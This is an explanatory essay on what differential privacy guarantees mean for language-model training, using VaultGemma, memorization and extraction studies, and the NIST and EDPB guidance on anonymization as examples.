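An $\varepsilon$ of 8 guarantees little privacy by itself, but researchers accept such values because stronger privacy makes models less accurate. Modi and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 results from 2021 and 2022 in which the best private model reached only 60% accuracy at $\varepsilon\approx1$. Getting above 80% required an $\varepsilon$ of about 8, while training without privacy exceeds 99%.

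Training may be more private than its $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair suggests. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a single pair is incomplete, because it allows for highly accurate attacks that the actual algorithm may rule out. For example, against a Gaussian mechanism with $\varepsilon=8$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$, the best attacker, starting from even odds, correctly guesses whether a record was in the training data only about 80% of the time. That figure is an average over possible runs, and in about 2.7% of runs where the record is present, the attacker still becomes more than 99% sure that it is.

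### Secrets that are hard to guess

At $\varepsilon=8$, an observer may be almost certain that a record was in the data and still have little chance of guessing a six-digit number in it. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a general bound on the chance of guessing such a secret. Let $\kappa$ be the best chance of guessing it within $m$ tries for someone who has not seen the model but knows everything else, including the rest of the training data. A model trained without the record gives this person no new information about the secret, so their chance is still at most $\kappa$. Including the record can raise it to at most $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa+\delta$.

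The same argument shows how unpredictable a secret must be for DP to protect it. Unpredictability here is the min-entropy $H_\infty$, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the likeliest value. Under pure DP, the attacker's chance of success stays at or below $\tau$, for any $\tau$ up to 1/2, if

$$H_\infty\ge\varepsilon\log_2e+\log_2(m/\tau).$$

To limit an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try to 1%, the secret needs about 9.5 bits at $\varepsilon=2$ and 18.2 bits at $\varepsilon=8$. A random six-digit number has 19.9 bits, which is enough in both cases. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, and at $\varepsilon=8$ the bound allows an attacker to guess it up to 30% of the time. A yes-or-no diagnosis has at most one bit, so the guarantee protects it no better than it protects membership.

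This is why *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) can state that preventing reconstruction takes substantially less noise than preventing membership inference. But $\varepsilon$ alone does not determine how much protection there is. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) shows that one algorithm can resist reconstruction better than another with the same $\varepsilon$. An attacker who produces a plausible record also cannot be sure that it was in the training data, because DP limits the probability that it was, as *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) proves.

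The bound is useful only if $\kappa$ is small. If another training record contains the same secret, someone who knows the rest of the data already knows the secret, and the bound allows the model to reveal it.

### Facts that appear in several records

Removing a fact that appears in $k$ units takes $k$ changes to the dataset, and each change uses the DP inequality once more. If $D_k$ contains all $k$ units and $D_0$ contains none of them, then

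$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]+\delta\bigl(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\bigr).$$

The guarantee for the group is therefore

$$\Bigl(k\varepsilon,\;\;\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\Bigr).$$

If a fact appears in ten units, $\varepsilon$ rises from 2 to 20 and $\delta$ grows by a factor of 76 million. The guarantee then gives a random six-digit number no protection, because $e^{20}$ is far larger than the million possible values.

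These are upper bounds, and the real loss may be smaller. Che and colleagues prove that, even under pure DP, multiplying $\varepsilon$ by $k$ overstates how much a model can memorize from two or more copies. But repetition still weakens privacy substantially. In the earlier example of a hundred Gaussian releases with $\sigma=20$, the best possible attacker, starting from even odds, guesses whether one record is present with 60% accuracy. Ten copies of the record shift every release ten times as far, which raises the accuracy to 99.4%.

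A company can avoid this problem by choosing a larger unit, such as all of one user's data, and clipping each user's total contribution. This usually requires more noise for the same $\varepsilon$. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that two guarantees with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are not directly comparable if their units differ. Readers often lack the information to compare guarantees. According to Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *We Need a Standard*, organizations that use DP often do not fully disclose theirs.

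### VaultGemma

Google disclosed most of these details for VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained with DP from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) gives a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ under zero-out adjacency. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

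These sequences do not correspond to people or even to documents, because Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some sources more heavily than others, so a document can enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. For a short document that appears seven times, the group formula gives $\varepsilon=14$ and $\delta\approx2\times10^{-5}$. At 13 copies, $\delta$ exceeds 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences even if it appears only once.

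The formula is probably too pessimistic here. The reported settings imply that each sequence entered a batch only about four times in 100,000 training steps, so ten copies would rarely land in the same batch. A direct analysis could treat them much like one sequence sampled at ten times the rate.

The value of $\delta$ is about $1.4/N$, where $N$ is the number of training sequences (about 12.7 billion, from 13 trillion tokens). The usual advice is to keep $\delta$ far below $1/N$. At this value, the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair alone would permit a mechanism that publishes a random training sequence on every run. DP-SGD does not fail like this, because with Gaussian noise no output proves that a particular sequence was in the training data, but a reader cannot tell that from one $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair.

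Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in the blog post announcing VaultGemma that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. The first claim is fair for a phone number, which stays almost impossible to guess, but too strong for facts that are easy to guess, since an answer with a probability of 10% without the sequence could reach 74% with it. They add that protecting whole users would be better where the data clearly maps to users.

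To test for memorization, the VaultGemma Team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. The team found no exact matches and no approximate matches, which could differ by up to 10%. All the non-private Gemma models had detectable memorization on this kind of test. With no matches in a million random samples, the true rate for such samples is probably below 3 in a million. But we can infer little from random samples about the few passages that occur many times.

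In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for those passages. They tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Each had only one known continuation, and they left out simple repetitions.

| Model | Exact continuations |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% |
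| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% |

VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% with five attempts per passage. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not contradict the guarantee. They had no access to Google's training data, so they could not tell how often each passage appeared in it.

One of their examples allows a rough check. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, VaultGemma produced the second half, 20 effectively random characters. If only five training sequences had contained that hash, the probability of this would be at most about 1 in 2.6 million under the group formula. The probability of finding any such case among 14,460 passages would be at most 0.5%. If the guarantee is correct, the hash was very probably in more than five sequences. That is plausible, because five documents sampled seven times each would supply 35 sequences.

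Private training also reduced the model's factual recall. VaultGemma scored 11 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size scored 40. Gemma 3's newer design may explain some of the gap, but a model that can learn little from any one training sequence will probably miss facts that appear rarely.

### Data the theorem does not cover

Few companies train a language model with differential privacy from the start. A common alternative is to fine-tune a model that was trained without it, using DP-SGD on sensitive records. The theorem then compares fine-tuning runs on two datasets, both starting from the same original model. If that model memorized Alice's address from a web page, both runs start with the address, and the theorem does not require the noise to remove it.

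The VaultGemma Team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, especially if anyone can download its weights and search them for memorized text. VaultGemma's tokenizer, which fixes its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, is the non-private one from earlier Google models, so the guarantee does not cover anything the vocabulary reveals about the text used to build it.

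A finished service may also use data that was not used in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the service searches a database for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. If a clinic connects a privately trained model to its patient files, the privacy guarantee for training does not cover those files.

Protecting the database requires a separate mechanism with its own $\varepsilon$. *ScoreShield* (2026) proposes one for similarity scores, which measure how closely a query matches each stored item. In one set of tests with Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 55.5% with unprotected scores and 39.4% at $\varepsilon=1$, below the baseline of 46.4%. It recovered to 55.0% only at $\varepsilon=100$ and $\delta=0.01$. Noisy scores alone would not stop the model from repeating a passage that the search had placed in its prompt.

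The theorem also doesn't cover users' own prompts. If Bob pastes a medical letter into a chat, his privacy depends on who can read the conversation and whether the company later trains on it. The draft by Near and Darais points out that DP doesn't protect the original records during collection and storage either, and that a breach exposing them makes the guarantee worthless.

### Learning about people from other people's data

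Suppose a model trained on medical records learns that 800 of the 1,000 workers at a certain factory have a lung disease. An insurer who knows that Carol works there can infer an 80% chance that she has it. Without Carol's record the figure would be 799 out of 999, which is still about 80%, so the insurer could make the same inference if she had refused to share it. Differential privacy permits this inference.

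Defenders of DP argue that this is not a privacy failure, because the model learned about the disease from the other workers and Carol's participation did not cause the harm. According to Near and Darais, the promise of DP is that any harm from the analysis could have happened even if you had not contributed your data. A stricter rule would also prohibit most useful research. Nobody could publish the finding that a factory makes its workers ill, because that finding changes what others can infer about every worker.

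The objection is that Carol cares what the insurer knows, and her premium is the same whatever the source of the inference. Her consent also means little if refusing changes nothing. Language models make the problem larger because they can apply what they learned about millions of people to a few paragraphs by one person. Staab and colleagues call this "violating privacy via inference" in the title of a 2024 paper.

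The disagreement is partly about what "privacy" means. Carol has lost privacy if it means control over what others can find out about her, but not if it means control over the use of her own records. DP formalizes control over the use of records, and no useful training algorithm could fully guarantee control over what others find out. The inference about Carol is therefore not a defect in the algorithm, but a company that tells her the model "reveals nothing about you" is making a false claim.

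Protection also fades gradually between a few repeated records and a population. For a group of $k$ people with one record each, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, so a fact about a family of three gets some protection, while a fact about a factory of a thousand gets practically none. The group size at which protection runs out depends on $\varepsilon$, whether or not the group would consider the fact private.

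The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, takes a similar view of these inferences. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) propose a comparison that closely resembles DP, between an output produced from the original dataset and one produced after removing all of John Smith's data. If an inference about him works equally well with both outputs, it comes from the population at large and does not make the output his personal data.

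In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank's old loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new applicant who was never in the records. The records can still count as anonymous, but the conclusion about the applicant is personal data, so the GDPR applies to whoever uses it. The GDPR therefore protects someone like Carol when an inference affects her, without requiring the training algorithm to prevent the inference.

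### NIST and the European test for anonymity

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025) helps organizations interpret and compare DP claims. It replaced a 2023 draft that presented itself as a first step towards standards that would prescribe parameter settings. NIST describes the changes as making the language more precise. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final version, said of choosing $\varepsilon$ that there is "no simple answer" for how to balance privacy with usefulness. An organization can therefore use the guidelines to find weaknesses in a claim, but not to certify that a particular $\varepsilon$ is safe.

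European regulators instead ask whether a model is anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. For a model to count as anonymous under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, and regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

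| | VaultGemma's guarantee | The EDPB's test |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | Each 1,024-token sequence | Each person whose data was used |
| Against | Any observer using any method | Means reasonably likely to be used |
| Limit | $\varepsilon\le2$, $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ | "Insignificant" likelihood, with no number |
| Facts about a population | Permitted | Permitted, but a conclusion about a person is personal data |

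DP is stricter than the legal test in that it covers even attacks that nobody is likely to try. It also protects every unit equally, including the most unusual. This suits the legal test, which a model can fail because of one person.

However, the EDPB's comparison removes everything about John Smith, including pages that other people wrote about him, whereas the guarantee covers only one sequence. If those pages fill 50 sequences, the guarantee implies almost nothing about the comparison. Even user-level DP would not be enough, because it groups data by who supplied it rather than whom it describes.

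The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that regulators should consider, along with the choice of training data, code reviews, theoretical analysis and tests against attacks. None of these is conclusive. A successful test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks it covers, so VaultGemma's memorization result would be some evidence but would not settle the question.

The 2026 guidelines, adopted as a draft in July, update the EU's general advice on anonymization. The public consultation ends on October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft treats data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about them. Data that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but deciding that takes further analysis.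 An attack counts if it identifies even one person with enough confidence to treat them differently. An inference that is right for one unknown employee out of thousands does not count, because the attacker cannot tell which one.

Google DeepMind's product page for *VaultGemma* says the model "helps ensure privacy compliance". DP helps a company argue that a model is anonymous, most clearly for people who appear in only one or two sequences. But the EDPB also asks for evidence that no output relates to people whose data was used in training. Under a literal reading, a model fails this condition if it learned a head of state's birthday from thousands of web pages, and VaultGemma's guarantee allows it to do so.
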